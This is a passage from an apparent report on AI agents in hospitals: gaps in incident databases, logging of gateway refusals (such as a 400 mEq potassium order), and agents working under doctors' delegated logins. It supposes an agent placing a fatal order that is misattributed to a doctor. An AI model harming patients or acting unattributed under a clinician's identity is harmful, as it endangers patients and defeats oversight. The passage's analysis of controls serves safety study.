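Collections of incidents have the same gaps as the reports they draw on. According to the AI Incident Database, the OECD's incident monitor gathers its cases automatically from news sources. A rise in the monitor's numbers could therefore mean that agents are failing more often, more people are using them, or journalists have become more interested. It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database includes the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's letter in a general entry on transcription services that leak workplace conversations, so a count of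 entries would not count the hospital separately.

Incident reports also leave out the failures that controls prevented. If a gateway refuses an order for 400 mEq of potassium, the refusal is recorded only in a log. A hospital could publish how many tool calls its agents made, how many the gateway refused and how many of those refusals a pharmacist judged correct. These figures would give other hospitals a better idea of the controls' value than news stories do.

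### Harm to patients

None of these incident reports describes a patient harmed by an agent's tool call. Bettelheim mentions a bad health outcome only as a possibility that could lead to lawsuits. The lack of reported harm is weak evidence that agents are safe, partly because most agents now in hospitals do administrative work and cannot place orders.

Harm could also go unrecognised when an agent works under a doctor's login. In the Imprivata survey that Brinsa cites, 35% of respondents run their clinical agents under delegated clinical identities, and another 46% use both these and separate service accounts. A hospital could investigate a fatal overdose as a doctor's prescribing error without learning that an agent had placed the order.
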